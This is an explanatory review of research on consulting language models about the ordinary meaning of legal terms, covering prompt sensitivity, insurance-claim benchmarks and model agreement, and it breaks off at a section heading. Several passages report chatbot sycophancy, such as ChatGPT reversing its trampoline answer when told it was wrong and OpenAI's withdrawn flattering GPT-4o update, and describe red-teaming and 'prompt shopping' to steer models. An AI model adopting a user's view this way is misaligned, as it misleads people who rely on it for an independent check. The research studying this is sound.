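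These four results come from very different processes, although they look like readings on one scale. The "90%" is text that the model predicted, and Grimmelmann and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave that text a probability of about 0.54. Models also produce some numbers more readily than others. When the researchers had GPT-3.5 fill in the blank in "Rating = __ / 100" with no other context, it gave 50, 0, 10, 90 or 60 about 45 percent of the time. An average rating of 41 may therefore partly reflect a tendency to produce round numbers.

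The 20 wordings come closest to testing whether phrasing matters. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) describes five scenarios, with 20 machine-written paraphrases of each prompt. Twenty paraphrases are enough to reveal a large effect but could easily miss a smaller one. If one wording in ten reversed a model's answer, a set of 20 would contain no such wording about one time in eight (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12).

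In *Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, the law professor Jonathan Choi extended the test to 2,000 paraphrases for each of the five disputes, or 10,000 prompts in all. With 2,000 paraphrases per dispute, the worst-case margin of error on the share of yes answers falls from about 22 percentage points to about two. According to *Not ready for the bench*, he found that rewording made the models unreliable, and that the pattern differed between models. Some paraphrases in such a large set may have shifted the question slightly, which would exaggerate the problem. Even so, his result is stronger evidence than any single striking reversal, because it doesn't depend on picking out the wordings that caused trouble.

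### The prenuptial agreement

*Generative Misinterpretation* reanalyses Arbel and Hoffman's cases and finds two gaps that supporters of the method would have to close. The **reliability gap** is that small changes to the prompt, the model or the settings can reverse the result. The **epistemic gap** is a problem of validity, since even a consistent result might measure the wrong thing.

The clearest example of the reliability gap is the prenuptial agreement from the Florida case *Famiglio*. The agreement measured the length of the marriage up to the date when either spouse filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew the petition, and filed again several years later. Millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. Arbel and Hoffman put the question to OpenAI's davinci-003 and looked at the probabilities it gave to words that could fill the gap in "The ___ filing". It gave "second" 94.72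 percent and "first" 0.68 percent.

By the time Grimmelmann and colleagues tried to repeat this, OpenAI had retired the model. They used the replacement that OpenAI recommended, with everything else unchanged, and "first" came out more than twice as likely as "second". The result also depended on how the model began its sentence. After "the", "first filing" was about twice as likely as "second filing". After "the date of the", "second" was about five times as likely as "first". Both openings could lead into an answer to the same question, and an English speaker would hardly read the contract differently depending on which one she used.

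Arbel and Hoffman had suggested avoiding this problem with multiple-choice questions, so that the model doesn't have to compose a sentence. When Grimmelmann and colleagues tried this, GPT-3.5 chose option A 91 percent of the time, whether A was the first filing or the second. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet did much the same, choosing A 96 percent of the time when it was the first filing and 94 percent when it was the second.

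People have a milder form of this bias. Scher notes that survey respondents may spend more time thinking about the first option on a list than about later ones. Researchers can correct for this by swapping the order for half the respondents and combining the results. Doing the same with GPT-3.5's answers removes the bias and gives each filing about 46 percent. The original answers therefore showed no preference between the filings and contained no information about the contract.

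One exception in the same results helps Arbel and Hoffman. Claude 3 Opus, the most capable Claude model tested, chose the second filing in both orders, with probabilities of 90 and 100 percent. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also seemed less sensitive to the order, although they often made no choice at all. However, the parties' names affected them. GPT-4 Turbo immediately chose the second filing 18 percent of the time when Jennie filed and Mark paid, and 49 percent of the time when they swapped roles. For GPT-4o, the figures were about 24 and 47 percent. Better models seem to avoid the crudest error, which is sensitivity to order, but remain sensitive to names, which a judge would be less likely to think of testing.

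Technical choices outside the prompt can matter just as much. Another case, which arose after Hurricane Katrina, concerned whether "flood" in an insurance policy includes man-made floods. Arbel and Hoffman compared embeddings, as Gries did for "vehicle". Grimmelmann and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same models and terms, but varied the reference point for measuring similarity and the method of rescaling the results. With two reasonable options for each, they got four different results. One combination reversed the original finding, and another failed Arbel and Hoffman's own check with unrelated phrases such as "tears of joy".

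### Arbel and Hoffman's defence

Arbel and Hoffman anticipated several of these objections. They presented their examples as an introduction to a technique that still needed development and validation, and they wanted judges to use it to aid their own judgment. They warned readers not to take the probabilities literally, since a model that begins with "The first filing" might continue with "would not control". They thought the direction in which an answer moves when the model receives new evidence is informative, but the exact number isn't. They also warned of "leading prompts" and advised judges to check one company's model against another's.

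Their main defence is that most contract disputes involve too little money to pay for surveys and expert witnesses, and that lawyers already argue from dictionaries and rules of thumb that give uncertain results. A cheap method that is "good enough" could therefore be an improvement even if it is sometimes wrong. This is a fair standard, and it means we can't reject models merely because they are imperfect. But applying it requires some idea of how often the method is wrong, and a result that reverses when two options are swapped is no better than a coin toss.

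Arbel and Hoffman also say that there is no ground truth about what the parties to a contract intended, so a court has to settle for the best guess. Grimmelmann and colleagues reply that the argument is circular if the model's output then counts as the best guess. They see a similar problem in *Snell*, where Newsom was reassured because ChatGPT's definition "squared with" his own impression, and they ask what he would have done if it hadn't. A judge who accepts a model's answer when it matches his impression, but keeps looking when it doesn't, is relying on his own view.

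Research on computer benchmarks gives some support to Arbel and Hoffman's suggestion that more sophisticated models tend to converge on meaning. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the measured prompt sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. Rigid scoring can mark a correct answer wrong for using a synonym. When Hua and colleagues had another model judge the answers, the variation between prompts fell substantially. They concluded that modern models vary less between prompts than people had believed.

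This criticism applies to some of the *Famiglio* results. Comparing only the probabilities of "first" and "second" ignores the rest of the sentence, as Arbel and Hoffman themselves pointed out. The criticism doesn't explain the multiple-choice results, where the letter is the whole answer, or the 1,000 runs of the trampoline question. Benchmark questions also usually have a correct answer that a good model can settle on. Courts mostly argue about borderline uses of words, where several answers are defensible and small influences can more easily change the result. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting from the bench*, have since examined models' answers to this harder kind of question, using disputed insurance terms.

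Consistent answers can also mislead. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) evaluated 21 models that developers use to grade other models' answers, covering about 541,000 judgments. They object that the usual check on these graders counts exact matches without correcting for chance, which makes the graders look more discerning than they are. Similarly, a chatbot that said yes to nearly every question about ordinary meaning would call the trampoline landscaping under every wording, but it would also call a garage landscaping. Researchers who test rewordings therefore need to ask about some things that the word plainly doesn't cover.

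### Hints in the question

A question can also suggest its own answer. Waldon and colleagues tested whether this could happen to a judge who took every reasonable precaution. They used Mistral's Ministral-8B, a small instruction-tuned model that anyone can download, with a low temperature of 0.1 and a fixed seed. They described the exercise as red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

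They began with Newsom's exact prompts, and the answers largely matched the ones he got. Ministral's output defined landscaping broadly and described installing a trampoline as "a form of landscaping", though more precisely "hardscaping". Hardscaping covers non-living elements such as stone and concrete. The output defined "physically restrained" as being held back by physical force or means.

Waldon and colleagues then added a few words to the trampoline question: "Is installing an in-ground trampoline 'landscaping'? If not, what would you call it?" The model now answered that this is "not typically considered" landscaping in the traditional sense, and its suggested alternatives included "recreational structure installation". Waldon and colleagues regard the added words as neutral, because they raise the possibility of a no without favouring it. That seems slightly generous, since the addition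 gives the model something further to write only if the answer is no. A careful survey designer would probably avoid it for the same reason.

For the other phrase, they asked, "In ordinary English, what kinds of meanings are associated with the phrase 'physically restrained'?" The reply listed six meanings, the last of which was a feeling of being held back emotionally or psychologically. That meaning might help a prosecutor argue that a pointed gun restrains a cashier. Waldon and colleagues say that this clearly contradicts the first definition. But the new question was about a range of meanings, so a longer and looser list is a sensible reply. The first five meanings mostly involve physical control, which is consistent with the original answer. The example is better evidence of a judge asking a different question without noticing than of a model changing its answer to the same question.

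Waldon and colleagues used one small model, two phrases and a single seed, so they don't claim that the answers are representative, and they accept that larger models might be harder to lead. They also edited the prompts by hand until they got the answer they were looking for. The test therefore shows that an innocent-looking wording can reverse an answer, but not how often a judge would happen to use one. Choi's thousands of paraphrases are better evidence about frequency.

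Lee and Egbert used a much blunter hint. After ChatGPT answered that landscaping can include the trampoline, they replied that they thought the answer was incorrect and asked the original question again. They gave no reason and no new evidence about how people use the word. The Volokh Conspiracy post reports that the answer changed to "No", it "typically does not".

In the trampoline reversals found by Lee and Egbert, by Waldon and colleagues, and by Grimmelmann and colleagues, the favourable answers are that the work can be landscaping, and the unfavourable ones are that it typically isn't. Both could be true. What the models have learned about "landscaping" may therefore be more stable than the reversals suggest, and what changes may be whether they answer in the broad sense or the typical one. Asking explicitly about one sense might reduce the problem, but it wouldn't help a judge who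 asks Newsom's question and sees a reply that starts with "Yes" or "No".

### Why chatbots tend to agree

**Sycophancy** is a model's tendency to give the answer the user seems to want, and preference tuning can produce it even if no one intends it. Suppose a user writes that installing a trampoline surely isn't landscaping, and raters have to choose between a reply that agrees and one that politely disagrees. They may choose the agreeable reply somewhat more often, because agreement is pleasant to read and few raters will research the point.

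Training can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong tendency in a chatbot. In an invented example, raters pick the agreeable reply 60 percent of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1. In a common form of preference tuning, developers train a second model to score replies as the raters would, then adjust the chatbot to score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If they continue until the chatbot reaches the best balance between score and penalty, the odds of the agreeable reply grow by a factor of 1.5^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, the factor is 1.5^10, or about 58, so a chatbot that used to agree half the time would then agree about 98 percent of the time. Real training involves many other signals and seldom reaches that balance, so the effect is probably smaller in practice.

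In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. Waldon and colleagues cite this account as evidence that developers know their training methods can lead to sycophancy. OpenAI noticed the problem because the flattery was obvious to many people, but a slight bias towards the user's reading of a contract would attract much less attention.

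A chatbot should sometimes change its answer when a user objects, for example when she corrects it about her own address. But a judge who consults a chatbot about ordinary meaning wants a check on his own impression, and a chatbot that adopts his impression can't provide one. As Waldon and colleagues observe, a judge is unlikely to publish an exchange in which he told the chatbot it was wrong. Milder signals are harder to keep out. A judge could reveal his view by pasting in a draft opinion or one side's brief, or by asking a follow-up question only when the first answer surprises him.

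### Honest mistakes and prompt shopping

A judge can get a misleading answer without doing anything improper. He might ask once and happen to get one of the less common replies, or he might unknowingly choose a wording that favours his own view. Repeating the question exposes the first mistake, because more common replies soon appear, but not the second, because a slanted prompt can produce the same slanted answer a hundred times. To detect the slant, he would have to try other wordings, preferably written by someone who disagrees with him.

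Someone who wants a particular answer can also keep asking until the model gives it. On Lee and Egbert's figures, a lawyer who hoped to hear that a trampoline isn't landscaping in the traditional sense would have about an 86 percent chance of getting at least one such reply in ten tries (1 − 0.82^10). The lawyer could then quote that reply accurately, along with the exact prompt, and not mention the others.

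Waldon and colleagues call the search for a favourable wording "prompt shopping", after the older complaint that judges go "dictionary shopping". Scher argues that dictionary shopping undermines the predictability and restraint that textualists promise.

A library holds a limited number of dictionaries, and the other side can look up every one, but there is no limit to the ways of asking a model about landscaping. Waldon and colleagues note that software can already refine prompts with little human effort. Such a tool could search for a question that sounds neutral and still gets the answer its user wants. A disclosure rule would put that question on the record, but not necessarily the hundreds that the tool rejected.

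Prompt shopping is also easier to expose than dictionary shopping in one respect. An opponent who suspects a dictionary definition is unusual can only cite other dictionaries. With access to the same model, an opponent can run 2,000 paraphrases of the question and show the court how rare the quoted answer is. This works only if the model is still available when the other side reads the brief.

Judges may also be less suspicious of a chatbot than of a dictionary, because they have had decades to learn how lawyers misuse definitions. Waldon and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to stop looking for contrary information once a computer has given them an answer, and they think a chatbot's fluent, human style could make this worse. A judge who saw a chatbot agree with a view they already held would have little reason to try a second wording.

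Researchers also search among prompts, but for the more respectable purpose of matching how people answer. Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams, whose study of "vehicle" Newsom also drew on, queried GPT-3.5 Turbo in several ways and compared the results with Tobia's survey of ordinary people. *Generative Misinterpretation* reports that the results from three of their four methods differed significantly from the survey. The best prompt asked for beliefs on a graded scale. In a post for The Volokh Conspiracy, Lee and Egbert say that this prompt matched people's answers well for cars, trucks, buses and mopeds but poorly for wheelchairs, skateboards and toy cars.

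Engel and McAdams chose their prompt by checking it against real people's answers, which is a sensible method, and they weren't trying to favour one side. Lee and Egbert object that researchers can keep adjusting a query until it fits one set of data, and that the fit is then little evidence of how the query would perform on any other word. The items this prompt got wrong are also the kind that end up in court, since people rarely litigate clear cases, such as whether a truck is a vehicle. The prompt would be useful to a judge asking about "landscaping" only if it also matched people's answers for words that weren't used to choose it.

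## Insurance disputes put to models and to people

Engel and McAdams tailored their prompt to a single word. A harder test would need many disputes, each with its own contract wording and facts, and answers from both people and models. Researchers at Stanford University built such a test from 138 short insurance claims. They and a later group centred on Georgetown University have used the claims to test models ranging from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in 2022, to GPT-5.

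### 138 claims and 1,338 readers

One of the claims concerns Tom, whose home insurance covers "damage from wind speeds of at least 55 mph". A gale above that speed drives waves from a nearby lake into his house, and the waves damage the roof. It is unclear whether this is damage "from" the wind. In another version, the wind damages the roof directly. In a third, Tom is working on the roof in the same gale when his phone rings, and he drops a heavy toolbox in surprise.

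Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*, wrote 46 sets of three stories like these, adapting the policy wording from material that a global insurer publishes for its customers. (Waldon later led the 2025 article on the four myths about chatbots.) In each set, they expected most people to say that the policy covers one claim and doesn't cover another, and they expected people to disagree about the third, as with the claim about the waves.

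The researchers recruited 1,380 native English speakers in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research. Each participant read three claims, one of each kind, so each claim received about 30 judgments. Participants said whether the policy covered the claim (yes, no or can't decide), guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them, and rated their own confidence. The researchers kept the answers of 1,338 participants. Most of the 42 they excluded had given the unexpected answer to both of their easy claims.

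Each person received 85 cents for about three minutes' work. That comes to less than $1,200 for the whole study, or $8.50 per dispute, not counting the website's fees and the researchers' time. Newsom called surveys "wildly impractical", but at these prices many litigants could probably afford a simple one.

The study mainly aimed to check an earlier finding about overconfidence. In 2008 Solan and two colleagues had asked members of the public and American judges about insurance claims that depended on the words "pollution" and "earth movement". Opinion was roughly split, but people on both sides tended to believe they were in the majority. Waldon and colleagues found the same **false consensus** across many more terms. On the claims they expected to be divisive, participants overestimated agreement with their own view by about 15 percentage points.

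This bias can affect the outcome of a case. Courts often read an unclear contract term against the party that drafted it, which in insurance is usually the insurer. A judge who overestimates how widely others share his reading may treat an unclear term as clear, and the policyholder loses the benefit of that rule. An outside check on the judge's impression would therefore be valuable if it didn't have the same bias.

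Waldon and colleagues tested whether InstructGPT could predict how far people would agree about each insurance claim, and it predicted more agreement than there was. Its predictions improved markedly when the prompt included examples from the experiment's data, but they were still far from robust. A court that wanted the improved predictions would need some survey answers to put in the prompt.

The human answers are an imperfect standard for judging models. People answered yes 89 percent of the time when the researchers thought the policy plainly covered the claim, but answered no only 72 percent of the time when the researchers thought it plainly didn't. Some participants may have sided with the policyholder regardless of what the words meant. Lee and Mouritsen had warned that survey respondents might do this, though Solan's study had found no sign of it. In a few sets, people gave much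 the same answers to all three stories, and Waldon and colleagues suggest that their own stories probably overestimated consensus.

### Nine versions of one question

Purushothama and colleagues put the same 138 disputes to 15 models. One was a June 2023 version of GPT-4. Anyone can download the other 14, which range from GPT-2, released in 2019, to versions of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights. Most of the downloadable models had only been pretrained, or pretrained and then instruction-tuned. The researchers chose them because Newsom's argument depends mainly on the amount of text a model was trained on, and they wanted to know whether pretraining on that scale is enough.

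The basic question named the policy's disputed term, as in "Considering just how 'landscaping' would be understood by ordinary speakers of English", and then asked whether the policyholder was covered, yes or no. The researchers measured the probability that each model gave to "yes" and to "no" as its next token, rather than waiting for a full reply. To check this shortcut, they read all 1,242 written replies from one of the large Llama models, and 1,217 matched the answer that the probabilities favored. Rigid scoring, which Hua and colleagues blame for much apparent prompt sensitivity, is therefore unlikely to explain the results.

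They also reworded the question in eight ways that left the dispute unchanged:

- offering "no or yes" instead of "yes or no"
- asking whether the policyholder was *not* covered
- asking whether the model agreed that he was covered, or agreed that he was not
- asking whether it disagreed that he was covered, or disagreed that he was not
- offering two lettered options, in either order

On the basic question, six of the 15 models gave the same answer to at least 127 of the 138 disputes, or 92 percent. Three of the six never varied: two small Llama models always answered that the policy covered the claim, and an instruction-tuned Llama with eight billion weights always answered that it didn't. Purushothama and colleagues compare such models to stopped clocks, which are occasionally right without measuring anything. Before instruction tuning, the eight-billion-weight Llama had given a mixture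 of answers, 80 of them "covered".

None of these six models has more than about eight billion weights, and a judge would be unlikely to consult any of them. GPT-4's answers were much less one-sided. Its answer was "covered" for 77 disputes, and most people gave that answer for 84.

Of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a dispute, there were only nine in which the model gave the same judgment across all nine versions. Coin tosses would have produced about eight (2,070 ÷ 256).

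The models' answers weren't random, though. If a model always answered "yes" and always picked option A, its answers would count as "covered" in five versions of the question and "not covered" in the other four, because the meaning of "yes" changes with the question. One of the small Llama models split five to four on 129 of the 138 disputes, as it would if it answered this way.

The figure of nine in 2,070 also understates GPT-4's consistency. GPT-4 accounted for five of the nine constant results, and on 125 of the 138 disputes it gave the same judgment in at least seven of the nine versions. Many of its changes in judgment probably came from the harder wordings. One version asks whether someone disagrees that John is not covered, a double negative that Purushothama and colleagues acknowledge people find difficult too. This version shifted GPT-4's probabilities more than any other.

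Four of the nine versions produced two thirds of the stray answers across all the models. Three of these versions used "disagree" or asked about agreement with a negative statement, and the fourth was one of those that listed lettered options. Purushothama and colleagues repeat the count without these four in an appendix. GPT-4 then gave the same judgment across the remaining five versions on 92 of the 138 disputes. This is a large improvement, but a third of its judgments still changed under fairly plain rewordings.

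Consistency alone would also be a poor way to choose a model. The smallest Llama's judgment stayed the same across those five versions on 109 disputes, more than GPT-4's did. But it was one of the models that answered "covered" to every basic question, so all 109 of those judgments must have been "covered".

Nobody tested the nine versions on people. The human participants saw one wording, which asked whether they thought the policy covered the claim, and could answer that they couldn't decide. The experiment therefore shows that models change their answers when the question changes, but not that they do so more than people would. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, point out that researchers have largely assumed this difference without testing it. People would presumably have trouble with the double negative too, though it is hard to believe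 that many would change their answers because "no" came before "yes".

### How closely the models matched people

To compare the models with people, Purushothama and colleagues subtracted each model's probability for "not covered" from its probability for "covered". They plotted the difference against the share of people who had said the policy covered the claim, and fitted a straight line. The measure of fit, R², is the proportion of the variation in human opinion across disputes that the line accounts for. It is 1 if the points lie exactly on the line, and 0 if the model's probabilities do not help predict human opinion.

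The table gives results for some of the models. For each model, the R² and the share of majorities predicted come from whichever of the nine versions best fitted people's answers, so they show the model at its best.

| Model | "Covered" answers to the basic question (of 138) | Best R² | Human majorities predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77 | 0.60 | 83% |
| Llama 70B, instruction-tuned | 59 | 0.52 | 79% |
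| Llama 70B, pretrained only | 28 | 0.25 | 69% |
| Ministral 8B, instruction-tuned | 75 | 0.27 | 69% |
| Llama 8B, instruction-tuned | 0 | 0.20 | 67% |
| Llama 1B, instruction-tuned | 138 | 0.01 | 38% |
| Always answering "covered" | 138 | – | 61% |

Size and later training both seem to matter. Only the top two models had an R² above 0.5, and the largest pretrained-only model did no better than an instruction-tuned model with about a ninth as many weights. This counts against the idea that pretraining on a vast amount of text is enough. The large Llama also predicted people's answers much better after instruction tuning, which complicates the argument that later training mostly distorts what a model has learned.

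The choice of question affected even the better models. For one of the nine versions, the large instruction-tuned Llama's probabilities moved in the opposite direction from human opinion. For another, they rose and fell somewhat with human opinion, but the model's answers were overwhelmingly "not covered", so a user who saw only the answers would have missed this partial match.

GPT-4's 83 percent accuracy depends on a cutoff that the researchers set using the human data. A judge would naturally read the model's answer as "covered" whenever "yes" was more probable than "no". The researchers instead set the cutoff where people were evenly divided, which was where the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no" was −0.25. If GPT-4 gave "yes" a probability of 0.4 and "no" 0.6, the difference would be −0.2, so the researchers would count the answer as "covered", although the chatbot would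 have answered "no". A judge who hadn't surveyed anyone could not know to make this correction, which is why Purushothama and colleagues call the figure an "oracle" accuracy. The accuracy of GPT-4's plain answers may well be lower.

The same fitted line shows that GPT-4's probabilities were too extreme to read as shares of the population. The line predicts that about 83 percent of people said the policy covered the claim when the model gave practically all its probability to "covered", and about 30 percent when it gave practically all to "not covered".

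GPT-4's 83 percent accuracy is better than the 61 percent it would have scored by always answering "covered". Its 17 percent error rate is also a little lower than the 20 to 35 percent that Tobia mostly found among people relying on a dictionary or a corpus. But his participants were classifying objects under single words, and nobody has tried dictionaries or corpora on the 138 insurance claims. Purushothama and colleagues think that being wrong one time in six defeats the purpose of the tool. Martínez, who used decided cases in *Traditional and Computational Canons* (2025), reports a similar rate for GPT-4 but views it more favourably.

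The figure also rests on only 138 disputes, so its margin of error is about six percentage points either way, and somewhat more because the disputes come in sets of three that share a policy. The claims and the human answers have been public since 2023, and Purushothama and colleagues warn that every model except GPT-2 may have trained on them, which would make the models look better than they would on a new policy.

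### The bathtub full of paint

In one dispute, Belinda's home insurance covers damage from water that escapes suddenly and unexpectedly from an "internal source", for example when a pipe bursts. Belinda, a sculptor, fills an upstairs bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in. The tub cracks, and the paint seeps through the floor and damages her walls. Only 17 percent of people thought the policy covered this. GPT-4, by contrast, gave "covered" a probability 0.85 higher than "not covered".

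Most people presumably said no because paint isn't water. They had simply said whether the policy covered the claim, whereas GPT-4 was asked to consider how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source", and a bathtub inside the house is plainly an internal source. GPT-4 may have answered this narrower question correctly and missed the obvious objection to the claim. A careful human reader could also miss it if someone pointed them to the wrong phrase.

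If so, the example shows more about how easily a question can misdirect GPT-4 than about its knowledge of the word "water". That may worry a court more than a poor grasp of the word would, because lawyers and judges choose which phrase to ask about, as Newsom did when he asked about "landscaping". They may leave out the words that would matter most to an ordinary reader.

### GPT-5, with and without reasoning

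GPT-4 was already three years old when Purushothama and colleagues presented their results in June 2026, and they accept that newer models might do better. Some of the same researchers have since tested GPT-5. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider gave it disputes based on the same material and collected new human judgments to compare with its answers. They ran the model with and without "reasoning", in which it writes out intermediate steps before answering, and used fewer rewordings than the earlier study.

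According to Purushothama and colleagues, GPT-5 with reasoning was relatively robust to changes in the question, but its answers still did not match human judgments well enough. The improvement in stability is unsurprising, because a model that can reason in steps may work out that disagreeing with "John is not covered" means thinking that he is covered, whereas the earlier method used only the first token.

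The remaining mismatch is harder to explain away than GPT-4's. A double negative may cause a model to answer wrongly even if it otherwise interprets the policy correctly. But if a model's answers are consistent across wordings and still differ from most people's, the model is probably interpreting the policy differently. A judge who followed Newsom's advice and tried several wordings would get consistent answers, and could not tell from them that ordinary readers disagree.

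Reasoning might contribute to that disagreement. *When Reasoning Becomes Overthinking* found that GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than GPT-4.1, a model without reasoning, at a legal classification task. Performance fell as the models reasoned more, because they treated ambiguous terms too critically. Legal classification is a different task from judging ordinary meaning, so the result is only suggestive here. But ordinary policyholders probably don't search a clause for every possible difficulty, so a model that does may be a worse guide to how they read it, even if it gives a better legal analysis.

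Another possible cause is how developers train models to reason. They often reward the model for reaching answers that a computer can check, as in mathematics, where everyone who reasons correctly should agree. Ni, Fan and colleagues note in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* that it has been unclear whether such training helps a model represent reasonable disagreement between people.

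GPT-5, released in August 2025, appears to be the newest model that researchers have tried on these insurance disputes, and companies have released considerably stronger models since. The scores for GPT-4 and the small Llama models are therefore weak evidence about the chatbots that judges could consult today. The finding about GPT-5 is more relevant because it suggests that a model's answers can become much more stable without a matching improvement in agreement with people.

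### What one answer is worth

A model that is right 83 percent of the time still provides some evidence. A **likelihood ratio** measures how strong that evidence is by comparing the probability of an answer if a claim is true with its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose a judge wants to know whether most readers would say that a policy covers a loss, and a model answers "covered". Suppose also that the model matches the majority view 83 percent of the time, whichever view that is. The probability of this answer is then 0.83 if most readers would say the loss is covered and 0.17 if they wouldn't, so the likelihood ratio is 0.83 ÷ 0.17, or about 4.9.

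To use the ratio, the judge multiplies it by the odds he would have given beforehand that most readers would say "covered". If he had no idea, those odds were 1 to 1, and they become 4.9 to 1, a probability of 83 percent. If he thought the chance was only 20 percent, the odds were 1 to 4, and they become about 1.2 to 1, or 55 percent. The same answer makes an undecided judge fairly confident but leaves a sceptical one close to undecided.

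The margin of error on 83 percent runs from about 77 to 89 percent, so the data are compatible with ratios from roughly 3 to 8.

The model's errors may not be symmetric either. With 83 percent accuracy, GPT-4 misjudged about 23 of the 138 disputes. People favoured coverage in 84 disputes and opposed it in 54. If GPT-4 wrongly predicted "covered" in 18 disputes and "not covered" in five, a prediction of "covered" would have a likelihood ratio of only about 2.8, compared with about 11 for "not covered". A court would want to know both ratios, because a model that errs mostly towards coverage gives much weaker evidence when it predicts "covered" than when it predicts "not covered".

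### When three models agree

Judge Newsom consulted three companies' chatbots in *Deleon* and took comfort from their agreement. If three models were each right 83 percent of the time and made their mistakes independently, he could multiply their likelihood ratios of 4.88 each. The combined ratio would be about 116, which would raise a 50 percent probability to 99 percent.

Independence here means that when one model is wrong about a policy, the others are no more likely than usual to be wrong about it. This is implausible because the models share much of their training text and their developers tune them in similar ways. The judge also sends them all the same question, so wording that draws attention to "internal source" rather than "water" can mislead all three.

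Even modest shared error removes most of the benefit of consulting several models. Suppose a dispute has a 10 percent chance of misleading all three models together, and that they otherwise err independently, with each model's overall accuracy still at 83 percent. All three would then be right about 71 percent of the time and all three wrong about 10 percent of the time. Their agreement would have a likelihood ratio of about 7, compared with 116 if all their errors were independent. An undecided judge would become 88 percent confident, about five percentage points more than after consulting one model.

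The two small Llama models that always answered "covered" agreed with each other on all 138 disputes, but their agreement provides no information about any of them.

Outside insurance, *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026) compared 34 models on 169 radiology questions. When the most popular answer was right, typically 88 percent of the models had chosen it, compared with 56 percent when it was wrong. On average, then, stronger agreement was a sign that the answer was right, though the models sometimes converged on a wrong one.

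*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) measured how reliable agreement among models is. On competition mathematics, models that made mistakes tended to make different ones, so a shared answer was very probably correct. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the models shared misconceptions. Unanimous panels were right at most 77 percent of the time on GPQA and 70 percent on MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge, and requiring more agreement couldn't raise those figures.

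Agreement between models is also weaker evidence of a correct answer on coverage questions than in mathematics, because coverage questions are yes-or-no. Any two models that get one wrong will agree, whereas two models that get a hard calculation wrong will rarely give the same answer, since there are many possible wrong answers.

The research on insurance disputes lacks a figure for how often two good models misjudge the same claim. Purushothama and colleagues have published their results, so someone could calculate it for GPT-4 and the large Llama without rerunning either model.

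### Accuracy where people disagree

An average over 138 disputes can also hide where the errors fall. The researchers wrote 92 of the disputes to be easy and 46 to be divisive. If a model with 83 percent overall accuracy got, for example, 95 percent of the easy disputes right, it would be right on only about 60 percent of the divisive ones. Its likelihood ratio on those would be 1.5, so its answer would raise an undecided judge's confidence in that answer from 50 to 60 percent.

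Litigated cases mostly resemble the divisive disputes, because the cases that reach a judge tend to be ones in which both sides have a plausible reading. An insurer is unlikely to go to court over a roof that the wind has plainly torn off, and few policyholders would sue over a dropped toolbox. The relevant measure is therefore a model's accuracy on divisive disputes, which its overall accuracy probably overstates.

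Accuracy on such disputes is hard to measure fairly with about 30 readers each. If 55 percent of Americans would say that a policy covers a claim, a majority in a random sample of 30 would say the opposite about 23 percent of the time. A model that correctly predicted the national majority would then seem wrong. Some of GPT-4's apparent errors may be of this kind, and a test meant for courts would need many more readers for each close dispute.

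Predicting which answer a bare majority of readers would give may also be the wrong goal. If readers divide 55 to 45, the most useful fact for a court is that they are divided, because the rule that courts read unclear terms against the insurer may then apply. A model that answers only "yes" or "no" doesn't show this division, even when it picks the more popular side.

Some evidence suggests that newer models can reflect disagreement among people if the question allows it. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) gave models and three human annotators the same questions, with "uncertain" as a possible answer. Every model chose "uncertain" more often when the annotators split two to one than when they were unanimous, and most often when all three gave different answers. However, most of the models chose "uncertain" too often. When they differed from an annotator, the annotator had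 usually taken a side and the model had answered "uncertain".

The results in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) are less encouraging. The paper compared 26 models with people on 25 questions about what is reasonable, the kind of judgment a court makes when deciding how quickly a shop should have cleaned up a spill. The models' answers broadly followed people's but varied less. If the same is true of insurance policies, a judge who asked several models about Tom's roof could get nearly unanimous answers on a claim that divides human readers.

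## Decided cases put to judges, lawyers, laypeople and models

Researchers had invented the insurance disputes, so no court had ruled on them and nobody could compare GPT-4 with judges. Eric Martínez, who teaches law at the University of Chicago, made that comparison in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, using 180 disputes that courts had already decided. He asked thousands of people how they read the disputed words and put the same questions to language models. The best models matched most people's reading about as often as the courts had. This is the strongest evidence so far for consulting models, but scholars disagree about what follows from it.

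### Canons and counter-canons

A linguistic canon is a rule of thumb about how readers understand a certain kind of wording. In *Tate v. Ogg* (1938), a Virginia law made it illegal to let any "horse, mule, cattle, hog, sheep, or goat" run loose on enclosed land. The state's highest court held that the law plainly didn't cover dogs or fowl, since they weren't on the list. This reasoning follows the canon lawyers call *expressio unius*, which says that naming some things implies excluding the rest.

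But people also use lists to give examples. *United States v. Hawley* concerned an instruction in the federal Sentencing Guidelines to count a defendant's earlier sentences, "including" certain minor ones that involved no prison time. The defendant argued that naming those sentences excluded others, but the court disagreed. In 1950 the law professor Karl Llewellyn set out canons in opposing pairs like this one, and argued that a judge can nearly always find one to support either result. Schneider and Anastasopoulos still ask, as a question for researchers, whether the canons generalize accurately about usage.

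The robocall case in which Chief Justice Roberts suggested a poll also depended on a choice between two canons. The statute covered equipment able to "store or produce" telephone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator". The last-antecedent rule applies a closing phrase like that only to the nearest item, here "produce", while the opposing canon applies it to everything in the series. The Supreme Court chose the second reading as the most natural.

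### 180 disputes and 6,906 readers

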